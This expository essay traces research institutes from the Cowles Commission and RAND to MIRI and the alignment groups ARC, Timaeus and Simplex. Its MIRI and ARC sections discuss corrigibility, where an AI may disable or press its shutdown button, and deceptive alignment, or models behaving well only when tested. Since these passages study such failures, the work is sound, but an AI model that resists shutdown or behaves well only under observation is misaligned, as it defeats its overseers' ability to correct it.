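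### The quarrel at Chicago

The Cowles Commission's worst relations were with other economists at the University of Chicago. Its disagreement with Milton Friedman over econometric models was part of a wider quarrel about mathematics, politics and jobs, which Dimand and Rivot reconstruct from letters and memoirs.

In 1946 the economics department had a short list of five candidates to replace Jacob Viner, who had left for Princeton. Marschak, Koopmans and Oskar Lange, all connected with Cowles, ranked the British economist John Hicks first and Paul Samuelson second. So did two other members, including Theodore Schultz, who became chairman that year. Three members who disliked mathematical economics and Keynesian policy ranked Samuelson last. Friedman eventually got the job.

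Marschak had wanted both Samuelson and Friedman at Chicago. In a memorandum to Hutchins, he called Samuelson a powerful system-builder and Friedman a strong critic of detail. He argued that an open controversy between two sincere thinkers would do little harm and might make Chicago's economics as strong as Cambridge's. The university made Samuelson offers in 1947 and 1949, but he declined because he worried that constant arguments with Friedman would push him to the left and take time from his research. Marschak's plan was attractive, but it required people who would enjoy the arguments.

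Politics made the arguments worse. Friedman believed that mathematicians tended to favour central planning because they expected every problem to have a clear solution that they could find. He had some grounds for suspicion. Lange, a socialist who had helped bring Cowles to Chicago, left in 1945 to become Communist Poland's first envoy to the United States. Linear programming had grown out of wartime planning, and Klein and Marschak hoped econometric models would help governments manage the economy.

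But the suspicion was wrong as a general rule, as the later models of Lucas and his followers showed. Lucas says that some people now see mathematical models as tools of the right.

The Cowles economists gave offence too. In 1947 Koopmans harshly criticised a book on business cycles by Arthur Burns and Wesley Mitchell in a review titled *Measurement Without Theory*. Burns and Mitchell had both taught Friedman, who defended Mitchell at length in 1950. In 1952 the Commission changed its motto, which had equated science with measurement, to "Theory and Measurement".

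Friedman also had a fair complaint about the Commission's writing. He asked the Rockefeller Foundation to urge the Commission's staff to translate their work out of an increasingly specialised jargon, so that other economists could judge it. When Friedman arrived, Chicago's doctoral students still needed special permission to take calculus in place of a foreign language, so few of them could have followed a Cowles monograph. Koopmans wrote an essay for such readers but did not publish it until 1957.

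By then the Commission had left Chicago. Koopmans planned to take a sabbatical in 1954, and in 1953 the Commission invited James Tobin, a Yale economist, to succeed him as research director. The job came with a professorship in the economics department. Tobin asked Schultz whether the department would have wanted him without the Cowles connection, and Schultz said no. Tobin declined, and so did Arrow. Clifford Hildreth, a former member of the Cowles staff, later gave a different but compatible explanation, that both men had mentioned the difficulty of raising a family in Chicago.

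When Tobin telephoned to refuse, Koopmans asked whether Yale might like to have him for his sabbatical. During that year he and others negotiated the Commission's 1955 move to Yale. "Poor Yale," Friedman wrote to Burns. In his memoirs Friedman could think of only two reasons for the move: Alfred Cowles's ties to Yale, where he had studied, and money that Chicago could not match. Dimand and Rivot consider any money from Yale minor next to the endowment it required of Cowles. Cowles had also turned Yale down in 1937 despite his ties to it.

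The quarrel was an institutional failure, but it did surprisingly little damage to the research. The Commission had already done most of its famous work, some of it while the arguments were at their worst. In a 1957 survey, heads of economics departments ranked Harvard, Chicago and Yale as the three best departments in the United States. Tobin recalled that Yale had not been among the major departments in 1950. Chicago remained excellent after losing Cowles and in time adopted much of Cowles's mathematics. At Yale, Cowles gained an endowment and colleagues who wanted it there.

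### RAND and the Air Force after 1960

RAND's disagreement with its patron, the Air Force, started later and came partly from RAND's success. The Air Force had accepted unusual terms in the 1940s, when it needed the advice and was RAND's only important client. In the early 1960s, it was less clear that the Air Force needed RAND's advice or was still its only important client.

Congress had begun to ask whether the armed forces relied too much on outside advisers. In December 1961 Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that some members were challenging the use of non-profit corporations, including RAND, to manage defence projects, though no committee had proposed a better way to get the same talent. Eugene Zuckert, the Secretary of the Air Force, responded by trying to bring RAND under tighter control.

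Collbohm refused to negotiate. In an April 1962 memorandum quoted by Hounshell, Zuckert's deputy, Max Golden, wrote that Collbohm had announced that the Air Force could give RAND what it wanted or close it down immediately. After listening for more than an hour, Golden accepted the old terms "with a gun at our head". He added that the Air Force, unlike RAND, could not risk the national interest.

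Collbohm had protected RAND's freedom to do independent work by threatening to close it, but such a threat works only as long as the client can't manage without the institute. The threat also gave the Air Force good reason to build up its own staff of analysts.

A second source of trouble was the Pentagon. Robert McNamara, who became Secretary of Defense in 1961, hired many people from RAND. Hitch became his comptroller, and Alain Enthoven, another RAND economist, became Hitch's deputy for systems analysis. They introduced budgeting methods that RAND had developed for the Air Force, which had rejected them. When a service wanted a new weapon, it now had to submit cost comparisons for perhaps four or five alternatives, and McNamara's office might choose one it did not want.

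*Cost/Effectiveness*, the 1963 magazine article with the convoy example, shows how this looked to supporters of the Air Force. The Air Force had set up RAND and paid for its methods, and civilians were using them to overrule it. McNamara favoured missiles over manned bombers because missiles could destroy targets more cheaply. The article objected that destroying known targets was only part of the job, since a crew could also search for targets that moved or that nobody had located. A magazine for Air Force supporters was bound to take that side, but the objection was serious, and it was another example of the specification problem.

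McNamara's office also paid RAND for more and more research, whose conclusions the Air Force often disliked. Hounshell argues that these developments alienated the Air Force, which began to do much of its systems analysis without RAND. Collbohm's old rule that the Air Force should be the only client had been restrictive, but it had spared RAND from serving two clients who disagreed.

Frank Stanton, who chaired RAND's board in the 1960s, saw that its dependence on government money made it vulnerable. In an oral history from Columbia University Libraries (2006), he said he could not think of a study the Air Force had forbidden, but he had expected a group of very bright people to offend the military or Congress sooner or later. He therefore pleaded with the Pentagon to pay a little extra for each job, so that RAND could save enough to run for a full year without government money and occasionally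 study something the Air Force did not care about.

In 1966 RAND decided to take up domestic social policy. Collbohm announced his retirement, and the trustees chose Henry Rowen to succeed him. Rowen had co-written the study of bomber bases and had since worked in the Pentagon and the Bureau of the Budget. Time's *Top Hand at Rand* reported that the appointment increased speculation about a turn towards social problems. Rowen hoped that RAND would run the Urban Institute, a new research centre for domestic policy, but President Johnson's staff kept RAND out. In 1968 he and New York's mayor, John Lindsay, set up the New York City-RAND Institute to bring the Pentagon's style of analysis to the city's agencies.

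The original arrangement, in which one generous client let RAND's researchers follow their interests, had broken down, and RAND became more of a policy institute with several clients. By the late 1970s it spent as much on domestic research as on national security. When military budgets rose in the 1980s, national security went back up to about 80% of its spending. RAND's own history presents the change as a natural extension of its methods to urgent problems at home, which is partly true. RAND also survived the loss of its patron's confidence, so it did not fail outright.

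## MIRI from 2013 to 2024, an institute for alignment theory

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit in Berkeley, California, has changed direction several times because its own leaders lost confidence in what they were doing, whereas RAND took up new subjects after it lost its patron's confidence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. Yudkowsky assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality, but he soon decided that this was wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to what people now call alignment. For most of the next decade it wrote about the dangers of AI, ran public conferences and built a community of people who took those dangers seriously.

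### The turn to mathematics

In early 2013 the Singularity Institute renamed itself MIRI. It had already handed its annual conference and its rationality courses to other organisations, and it made mathematical research its priority. MIRI (2013) gave several reasons. Groups at Oxford and Cambridge had begun similar public outreach, with a prestige that MIRI could not match. Good research on strategy or philosophy was hard to buy, because few people knew enough to do it. But a clearly stated mathematical problem could interest any mathematician with the right background, even one who did not share MIRI's worries. MIRI already had some evidence for this, because a draft result on its blog had drawn comments within hours from several professional mathematicians, including the Fields medalist Timothy Gowers.

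According to MIRI's *2013 in review* (2014), the staff chose problems by trying to sharpen philosophical questions into mathematical ones, which they hoped to turn into engineering problems later. They took von Neumann and Morgenstern's treatment of rationality as one example to follow. They often imagined an ideal agent, sometimes one with unlimited computing power, and asked what they would still not know how to specify. An outside survey for donors, *2018 AI safety literature review and charity*, similarly describes them as looking for places where current models of agents fail.

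One problem MIRI studied was self-improvement. Suppose an AI does only what it can prove to be safe, and it is deciding whether to build a faster successor that follows the same rule. To approve the successor, it must prove that whatever the successor proves is true. But by Löb's theorem, a consistent system of ordinary arithmetic can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" only for statements that it can already prove. The AI would therefore have to check the successor's proofs in advance, which defeats the purpose of building it. MIRI's researchers called this the Löbian obstacle. They called the wider search for agents that can safely approve their successors the tiling problem.

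In 2014 MIRI published a research agenda called "agent foundations". Its researchers believed that early theoretical work would make it easier to design aligned systems later, according to *MIRI posts its technical research agenda*. Much of the work came to focus on what they called embedded agency. Decision theorists usually treat an agent as separate from its surroundings, like someone playing a video game. But a real AI is part of the world it reasons about, is much smaller than that world, and may be able to alter itself.

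MIRI began with small, inexpensive workshops. Four people attended the first, in November 2012, and developed a probabilistic logic that gets around part of Tarski's theorem, which says that a formal language cannot define its own truth. Twelve attended the second. MIRI planned further workshops for four to eight people at about $5,000 each, and invited visiting fellows. It preferred to delay hiring until it knew which arrangements produced results. The staff it hired were unusual mathematicians whose taste in problems closely matched that of the existing researchers. One of them, Nate Soares, became executive director in June 2015.

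### Logical induction

MIRI's best-known theorem addresses a gap in how probability theory handles uncertainty that can be resolved by thinking alone. Someone who has not seen how a coin landed can reasonably give heads a probability of 50%, then look at the coin to find out. Someone who knows how to calculate π may be just as unsure of its 87,653rd digit, but has to work it out.

Standard probability theory does not allow this second kind of uncertainty. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Suppose the digit is in fact a 7. Then "the digit is a 7" follows from the rules of arithmetic, so anyone who is certain of those rules must also be certain of the digit. The ideal agent in Savage's theory would therefore know every theorem in mathematics. Savage recognised this problem in 1967.

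Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, proposed treating a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market:

- Each mathematical statement has a share, which is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A price of 75 cents means that the reasoner currently gives the statement a probability of 75%.
- A slow but reliable process, such as a computer working through all possible proofs, publishes more theorems each day.
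- Traders are computer programs that look at the prices each day and decide what to buy and sell. A trader is efficient if the time it needs on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.
- To judge a trader, add up its cash and shares in every way that the theorems published so far still allow. The trader exploits the market if these totals never fall below some fixed limit but can rise without limit.

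A reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficient trader can exploit its prices.

Suppose a reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and the proof appears on day 100. A trader who buys one share a day can never be down more than $50. After day 100, the trader gains 50 cents every day forever, so this reasoner is not a logical inductor.

A trader can also profit without knowing which statements are true. Suppose nobody can prove A and nobody can prove B, but there is a proof that at least one of them is true. If A costs 20 cents and B costs 30 cents, a trader can buy both for 50 cents and be sure of holding at least $1 worth of shares.

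The criterion weakens a requirement from an old argument for probability theory. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti had argued that a rational person's beliefs should not allow a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. But a bookmaker who knows one more theorem than the bettor can always arrange such bets. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore considered only bookmakers with limited time to calculate.

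It is not obvious that any reasoner can meet the criterion, because prices and trades depend on each other. Consider the statement "the price of this statement is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, the statement is true and traders should buy. Otherwise it is false and they should sell. To avoid this problem, the definition requires a trader's orders to change smoothly with prices. For example, a trader might buy ten shares at 49 cents, buy fewer as the price rises, stop buying at 50 cents, and sell ten at 51 cents.

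The proof then has three main steps:

1. Take a single trader. Raise the price of anything it wants to buy and lower the price of anything it wants to sell, keeping every price between $0 and $1. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, there are prices that this rule leaves unchanged. At those prices the trader buys only shares that cost $1 and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it cannot profit.
2. Combine all the efficient traders into one "supertrader", which takes account of more of them each day. Limit each trader's budget, and give later traders less weight, so that their combined losses are limited.
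3. Each day, set prices at which the supertrader can gain almost nothing. If any one trader could exploit the market, its unlimited gains would outweigh the others' limited losses, and the supertrader would make unlimited gains too. That cannot happen, so no efficient trader can exploit the market.

The first step works much like Arrow and Debreu's proof, in which a fictitious participant raises the prices of scarce goods. In principle, a computer can carry out the whole procedure.

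Many good properties follow from the criterion. For example, prices settle because a trader could profit forever from a price that kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents. The probabilities also become consistent in the long run, and the probability of each theorem approaches 100%.

A logical inductor can also learn patterns well before they are proved. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but there is no general proof of this and the program takes far longer to run on larger inputs. For each input n, one can still prove "the output is 0, 1 or 2" by running the program, which might take until day 2ⁿ. For large enough n, a logical inductor gives the nth statement a probability near 100% by day n. If the price kept dropping below 95 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy a share, wait for the proof and gain at least 5 cents. Similarly, if no efficient method can predict the later digits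 of π, a logical inductor learns to give each possible digit a probability of about 10%.

Garrabrant and colleagues list 17 properties that they and earlier writers had wanted from such a theory. They designed their method to have two of them, computability and resistance to exploitation, and proved that ten others follow. That is strong evidence that they found a good definition.

However, the method is useless in practice because it is extremely slow and its guarantees hold only in the long run, with no useful bound on how long that is. It also does not decide which questions are worth thinking about. Like every computable method that is consistent in the long run, it cannot always become certain of a general statement just because every example so far has confirmed it.

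Garrabrant and colleagues say that logical inductors are "not intended for practical use". They compare logical inductors with Ray Solomonoff's ideal method of prediction, which no computer can run. The basic idea of Solomonoff's method, to consult many predictors and trust the simple and successful ones, is now common in machine learning. So far no widely used method has come from logical induction. A shorter conference version, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), calls logical induction a partial solution.

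### Functional decision theory and corrigibility

In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Yudkowsky and Soares reconsidered the prisoner's dilemma for two people who reason identically. Both get $1,000,000 if they cooperate and $1,000 if they defect. A lone defector gets $1,001,000 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. Under causal decision theory, each person considers only what their own act would cause, so both defect. Under functional decision theory, each considers which result of their shared reasoning would be best, so both cooperate. Many philosophers reply that such cases merely reward irrational people. William MacAskill gave a harsher example, in which someone following the theory picks a box that they can see contains a live bomb, because a highly reliable predictor would almost never have put a bomb there for a person who picks that box. The theory also lacks a general account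 of what would follow if a fixed calculation had a different result.

A corrigible AI lets its operators correct it or switch it off. In 2015 Soares and colleagues tried to write down goals that would make an AI behave this way. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) summarises their conditions as requiring the AI to shut down when someone presses a button, neither prevent nor cause the pressing, build only agents that do the same, and otherwise pursue its ordinary goal. Suppose finishing a job is worth 10 points to the AI. If being shut down is worth 0, it has a reason to disable the button, and if being shut down is worth 20, it has a reason to press the button itself. Making the two values equal removes both motives, but then the AI has no reason to keep the button working. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves more generally that, across a broad class of settings,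 no single reward function can make an agent that maximises its total reward satisfy all the conditions.

### New foundations and a policy of secrecy

In 2017 MIRI began a second line of research alongside agent foundations. *2018 Update* (Soares, 2018) explains that recent progress in machine learning had alarmed many of the staff, that MIRI had more money than before, and that good engineers could contribute to the new work. The most ambitious aim of this work was to replace gradient descent, the method behind modern machine learning, which improves a system by making many small adjustments to its internal numbers. MIRI's researchers expected systems made this way to be too opaque to align, so they wanted an equally general method that people could understand from the start.

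The staff wrote much of their code in Haskell, a programming language popular with theorists, and MIRI hired Edward Kmett, a prominent Haskell developer. MIRI aimed to add ten researchers over 2018 and 2019, but by late 2018 it had grown by only two.

Soares described the purpose of both lines of research as "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. For example, a ten-year-old who hears that 8 plus infinity is still infinity may try to subtract infinity from both sides and conclude that 8 equals 0. The best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused, but a student today can learn the concepts that resolve the problem. By this standard, logical induction was a success even though nobody would run the algorithm, because a few years earlier nobody at MIRI could have written down a sensible way to assign probabilities to mathematical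 statements.

The Cowles work on identification was deconfusion in this sense, because it showed exactly why one cannot infer a demand curve from prices and quantities alone. But the Cowles economists could also test their models against the next year's figures, whereas Soares admitted that MIRI's progress was visible mostly through abstract arguments, with little support from demonstrations.

In 2018 MIRI also made its research "nondisclosed-by-default", so most results would stay inside the institute unless someone decided to release them. Soares mainly worried that a better understanding of alignment might help people build dangerous AI sooner. Some insights would be harmless, like interval arithmetic, which tracks rounding errors but doesn't speed up a calculation. Others might resemble probability theory, which helped people invent machine learning. It was hard to tell in advance which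 kind an insight would be. Researchers had also noticed themselves shying away from ideas they might later regret sharing, and reported thinking more freely at closed retreats. Secrecy would also save the time they spent explaining half-formed ideas.

Soares expected substantial drawbacks, because MIRI would find it harder to recruit, raise money, work with outsiders and get useful criticism. He still thought the research would go faster overall. An early drawback appears in the same update, where Soares wrote that he had stumbled on a solution to the original tiling problem but promised the paper only "eventually", as he was no longer putting much time into writing papers.

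RAND also kept some studies secret, but Air Force officers read them and could object, as they did to Paxson's proposal for cheap bombers. MIRI's unpublished work had no comparable readers.

### The failure of the 2017 programme

By December 2020 Soares and Yudkowsky had lost hope. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed". He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, chosen too hard a subject or started from a flawed theory, but he was sure it was moving too slowly, given how soon he expected very powerful AI. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the project, and others looked for new ideas.

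Outsiders could learn little from this failure because MIRI had published little of the work. RAND's bombing study also failed, but its analysts could identify the wrong objective and the missing bombs, and they chose later problems differently.

Abram Demski, a member of the agent foundations team, later criticised the secrecy in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024). Secret work had left him feeling somewhat burned out. He wrote that there had always been an idea at MIRI that "if we came up with something sufficiently good, something would happen", but it was unclear to him what would happen. He also thought the lack of outside feedback slowed the research significantly, the opposite of what Soares had predicted. He still believed that some research, mainly on dangerous capabilities, should stay secret.

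The research MIRI did publish in these years has held up better. In 2020 Garrabrant introduced Cartesian frames, a way of describing agents without assuming a fixed boundary between them and their surroundings. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory for reasoners who may not have thought of the true explanation of what they see. These reasoners judge a choice by its worst expected result over a set of probability distributions, as in the rule Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed for Ellsberg's urns.

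### The end of the agent foundations team

MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for a better plan. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 then impressed some staff more than they had expected, and the public and politicians were more willing to discuss human extinction than MIRI had thought. In January 2024, MIRI announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. It explained later that year that alignment research, its own and others', had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". It now considered an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely unless governments suspended the most advanced AI research. One staff member recorded a dissent, arguing that research was still what MIRI did best.

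The agent foundations team left MIRI at the end of June 2024. MIRI praised the team's "stellar work" but said that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had sponsored the team, no longer expected this research to produce significant results in time. The leadership had considered giving the team a different focus or keeping it as an independent group under MIRI's legal umbrella.

Readers of the announcement on LessWrong reasonably objected that a pause in AI development is most useful if someone uses the extra time, so an institute that wants a pause has a reason to keep its theorists. A MIRI employee replied that the institute still sponsored some alignment research, but that its leaders had too little hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it. Another reader had drafted an open letter against the closure, but after talking to the team decided that the team would be better off in an organisation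 that believed in its work.

MIRI based its decision on a forecast and had not found a mistake in the theory. Someone who expects AI to surpass people within a few years, with no pause, has little use for research that needs decades. The Cowles economists never had to meet such a deadline. If the forecast is wrong, or if governments agree to a pause, MIRI may have given up the work too early.

Garrabrant and others continued as independent researchers. A little over a month after losing his job, Demski had no funding and had started a Patreon page where readers could pay for his research. He planned to keep working on the tiling problem and to hold more of his research calls in public. Other members of MIRI's 2020 staff had left earlier for more experimental work. Evan Hubinger joined Anthropic, and Buck Shlegeris went on to run Redwood Research. Several new groups and a series of conferences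 have since taken up much of the theory.

### Who has used the results

Outsiders disagreed about the work from the start. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, judged that MIRI had made limited progress and that its agenda had little potential to reduce risk compared with other approaches. A year later it gave MIRI a much larger grant, partly because a respected machine learning researcher had reviewed logical induction very favourably.

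MIRI's work on corrigibility has probably had the most influence on other theorists. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied agents that do not learn to resist interruption. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that an AI will accept being switched off if it is trying to satisfy a person and is unsure what the person wants. *Corrigibility Transformation* points out that this result assumes the AI already has the right basic aim, which is a hard problem. Researchers are still revising the original conditions. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the rule against causing a shutdown, because an AI perhaps ought to encourage a shutdown if its actions would lead to a catastrophe.

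Experimenters have made more use of a 2019 paper by Hubinger, Garrabrant and three others. They warned that training may produce a system that has its own goals and behaves well only until it can safely stop. They called this deceptive alignment, and researchers at AI companies now run experiments on it.

Logical induction has fewer users. Caspar Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer adapted the approach for decision-making, with competing hypotheses bidding for the right to choose the next action. This begins to fill one of the gaps that Garrabrant and colleagues had acknowledged. Philosophers have paid some attention to functional decision theory, and MIRI reported that a philosophy journal had accepted a related paper by Soares and Ben Levinstein. But most philosophers still debate the older causal and evidential theories.

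## Independent alignment theory groups from 2021 to 2026

MIRI's theorists had begun with an ideal agent, but most of the groups that other researchers founded from 2021 onwards began with the neural networks that AI companies were already training. A neural network is a long calculation. Training adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the loss, which measures how badly the network does on its training examples. Engineers can read every weight in a trained network, but this does not tell them what the network will do with an input nobody has tried.

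The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to estimate how often a network will do something catastrophic. Timaeus has studied why training produces one solution when others would fit the examples equally well, and Simplex studies what a network has to keep track of to predict well. Agent foundations researchers kept working on MIRI's questions, mostly alone or in very small groups.

### The Alignment Research Center and heuristic arguments

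Paul Christiano, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI, founded ARC in 2021. Suppose a company has a program that can recognise catastrophic outputs. The company could estimate how often a model produces them by trying random inputs and counting, but if the model fails once in a billion times, it would take about a billion inputs to see a single failure.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* shows how knowledge of a model's structure could help estimate the probability of a rare catastrophe. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then 1 in 10¹⁸. Estimating this directly by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ inputs, but estimating the three probabilities separately and multiplying them would take only about three million.

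A proof that the three events are independent would be better, but proofs about large networks are usually infeasible. ARC therefore studies heuristic arguments, which treat quantities as unrelated until someone finds a reason they are related. Number theorists have long used such reasoning to guess how common pairs of primes like 11 and 13 are. A heuristic argument can be wrong, and a new consideration can overturn it.

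The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also wants its estimates to be "mechanistic", which roughly means never assuming that untested cases resemble tested ones. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* illustrates this by estimating what share of the numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion, have an even number of prime factors. Suppose someone checks 1,000 numbers at random and 520 qualify. The sampling estimate is 52%. A mechanistic estimate starts at 50%, since there is no known reason for a bias, and corrects only for the numbers checked, so it hardly moves. This approach makes sense for a model that might recognise tests and behave well only during them, because a thousand good answers would be little evidence of what it does when nobody is testing it.

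In 2025 ARC turned these ideas into a definite target, the matching sampling principle. This is the conjecture that, for every kind of network, some mechanistic method is at least as accurate as sampling with the same amount of computing. The method may use an explanation of the network's structure, as long as the explanation is not much longer than the network's list of weights. ARC requires the method to handle many randomly chosen questions with the same explanation, so that the explanation cannot simply contain the answer. In a more practical version, a second program monitors the training and builds the explanation in about the time that training takes.

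ARC believes this because it thinks a surprising result must have a cause. Suppose a circuit has 100 input bits, and a simple argument suggests that its output is 1 in half of cases, but the true figure is 49%. Several parts of the circuit might reuse the same inputs, which the explanation can describe. Or perhaps only ten of the bits matter, and 49% of their 1,024 combinations happen to give 1. The explanation can then list the ten bits, and the method can check the combinations.

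### ARC's theorem on random networks

According to the summary of a talk called *Low probability estimation*, ARC's researchers first beat simple sampling with methods that analyze a network's internals, then moved to simpler networks to develop the theory. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) proved ARC's strongest result so far in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a basic neural network in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. The problem is to estimate the average output of an MLP with random weights when its inputs follow a normal distribution.

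One unit is easy to analyse. Suppose it multiplies two independent standard normal inputs by 3 and 4, adds the results, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The sum has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the average output is 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. Estimating this average from 10,000 random inputs instead would typically give an error of about 0.03.

Later layers are harder because their inputs are no longer normal or independent. Wu and colleagues deal with this by keeping a summary of each layer:

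1. Start with the means and variances of the inputs.
2. Use the weights to work out how the next layer's sums vary, separately and together.
3. Work out how each unit's output rule changes this summary, including some measures of how far the values depart from a normal distribution.
4. Repeat for every layer, then read off the average of the output.

These measures are called cumulants. First-order cumulants are means, second-order ones are variances and covariances, and the higher ones are all zero for a normal distribution. In a wide random network, each unit adds up many small contributions, so most of the higher cumulants are small. If the network has n units per layer and the method tracks cumulants up to order K, the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ.

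For a fixed number of layers, the time needed to reach an average squared error of ε² grows in proportion to

- n²/ε² for sampling
- n/ε² for ARC's best method.

The proof covers units whose output rule is a polynomial, and it requires ε² to be at most about 1/n². Under these conditions, the advantage of ARC's method grows with the network's width.

Wu and colleagues also tested networks with 256 units in each layer, using about 17 billion samples to find the true averages. For the same number of arithmetic operations, the best versions of their method beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and by a factor of 10 to 100 with four. With eight, the most elaborate versions did worse than sampling. The method was especially good at rare events. It estimated probabilities near one in 570,000 with a relative error of less than 30%, using about as much arithmetic as 5,695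 samples, which would usually include no such event.

This is impressive because sampling is the standard method for such calculations, but nobody deploys a random network. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to copy another, ordinary training was slightly more efficient. They suspect their guarantees weaken as soon as training gives the weights some structure. ARC has since opened a contest to improve the methods for random networks, with at least $100,000 in prizes. According to the contest page on AIcrowd, methods for trained networks are the ultimate goal and "remarkably hard".

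*A Mike's-Eye View* says that ARC does not yet have a single non-trivial example in which it fully understands how to turn learned structure into a better estimate, and that continued failure to produce one would be "a huge red flag". There is also a theoretical obstacle to studying only the finished network. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond what running it reveals. If the same could happen to a network's weights, studying them after training would be hopeless, so ARC wants to watch the structure form during training.

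### Timaeus and singular learning theory

Jesse Hoogland, Daniel Murfet and others announced Timaeus in October 2023. They wanted to apply singular learning theory, which the Japanese statistician Sumio Watanabe had developed for models in which different parameter values can give the same predictions. Ordinary statistical theory assumes this doesn't happen, but large networks have a great many such redundancies. For example, if a network uses two weights only through their product, doubling one and halving the other leaves its predictions unchanged.

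The central idea is that learning favours solutions that occupy a large volume in the space of possible weights. The table compares two losses that depend on a single weight, w, and are both zero at w = 0.

| Loss | Weights with a loss below 0.0001 | Learning coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| w² | −0.01 to 0.01 | 1/2 |
| w⁴ | −0.1 to 0.1 | 1/4 |

The second solution has ten times as much room. In general, the room around a solution where the loss stays below ε shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, where λ is the learning coefficient. A small λ means that the solution is simple in the sense that matters for learning. For an ordinary model with d parameters, λ is d/2, which agrees with the common practice of counting parameters. For a network, λ can be much smaller. Murfet therefore argues that a preference for simplicity is more than a preference for few parameters or a short description.

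An ideal statistical learner balances simplicity against accuracy. Given n examples, it favours the solution with the lowest value of

- n × (average loss) + λ × log n.

Suppose solution A has an average loss of 0.10 and a λ of 5, while solution B has an average loss of 0.09 and a λ of 20. With 1,000 examples, the totals are about 135 for A and 228 for B, so learning favors A. With 100,000 examples, they are about 10,058 and 9,230, so it favors B. The switch is fairly abrupt, at around 14,000 examples. The theory suggests that learning goes in stages. In 2024, Hoogland, Murfet and colleagues found distinct stages in how small transformers, the kind of network behind modern language models, learn to use information from earlier in a text.

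When Timaeus began, its founders were unsure whether anyone could estimate the theory's quantities for large networks, or whether its predictions held for realistic ones. Timaeus estimates λ by randomly varying the weights near a trained solution and measuring how much the loss rises. By the end of 2024, it reported that it had verified key predictions and scaled its main techniques to models with billions of parameters.

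Its researchers then measured susceptibilities, which describe how parts of a network would respond to a slight change in the training data. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) maps these responses in a small language model at four points in its training, between step 900 and step 49,900. The maps showed a known circuit and a previously unknown structure that seems to count spaces. For *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026), the researchers used a model with 14 million parameters. They calculated a set of susceptibilities for each of 780,000 tokens (words or pieces of text) in context, then grouped similar sets together. They found that the model had learned hundreds of patterns, such as how sentences begin and how mathematical notation works.

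*Patterning* (2026) reverses the method, using knowledge of how the network responds to each small change in the data to work out which change would produce a desired response. In the first experiment, the researchers sped up or delayed the formation of an induction circuit by giving some training examples more weight than others. An induction circuit finds an earlier use of the current word and predicts whatever followed it, so if "Harry Potter" has already appeared, it predicts "Potter" after "Harry".

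In the second experiment, the researchers trained a network to tell whether brackets balance. Different methods can fit the same training examples. For instance, the network might check only that there are as many opening as closing brackets, or it might also check their order. These two methods give different answers for ")(". The researchers could select which of two methods the network learned by choosing data according to each method's learning coefficient.

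This experiment bears on a central problem in alignment, because an honest model and one that behaves well only when watched may also agree on every training example. But brackets are an easy case, because the researchers knew both methods in advance, and nobody can yet describe honesty in a large model that precisely. The reasoning also depends on ordinary training finding the solutions that the ideal learner would favour, which is uncertain.

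In June 2026 Timaeus's leaders and the alignment team of the UK's AI Security Institute launched a larger non-profit (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 461*). They first called it Sequent and later renamed it Resolution. They say that singular learning theory may show which "knobs" affect a model's behaviour and when to turn them, but not how to set them.

### Simplex and computational mechanics

Adam Shai and Paul Riechers founded Simplex to apply computational mechanics to neural networks. This branch of physics concerns what an observer must remember about a random process to predict it as well as possible.

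Suppose a machine has two hidden modes. It prints A 80% of the time in mode 1 and 20% of the time in mode 2, and otherwise prints B. After each letter, it has a 10% chance of switching modes. An observer sees only the letters and starts with no idea which mode the machine is in.

| Letters so far | Probability of mode 1 | Chance that the next letter is A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| A | 74% | 64% |
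| AA | 84% | 70% |
| AB | 43% | 46% |

The middle column is the observer's belief state. It contains everything in the past that helps to predict the future, so an observer who knows it can forget the letters. Each belief state is a point on a line if there are two modes, and a point in a triangle if there are three. In the triangle, even a simple machine can produce an intricate fractal pattern of points.

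A language model also learns by predicting the next item in a sequence. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained a transformer on the output of machines like this one, then looked for the belief states in the network's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes the sequence. They found the predicted pattern and could extract it with a simple linear formula, although the network was trained only on the letters and never on the hidden modes.

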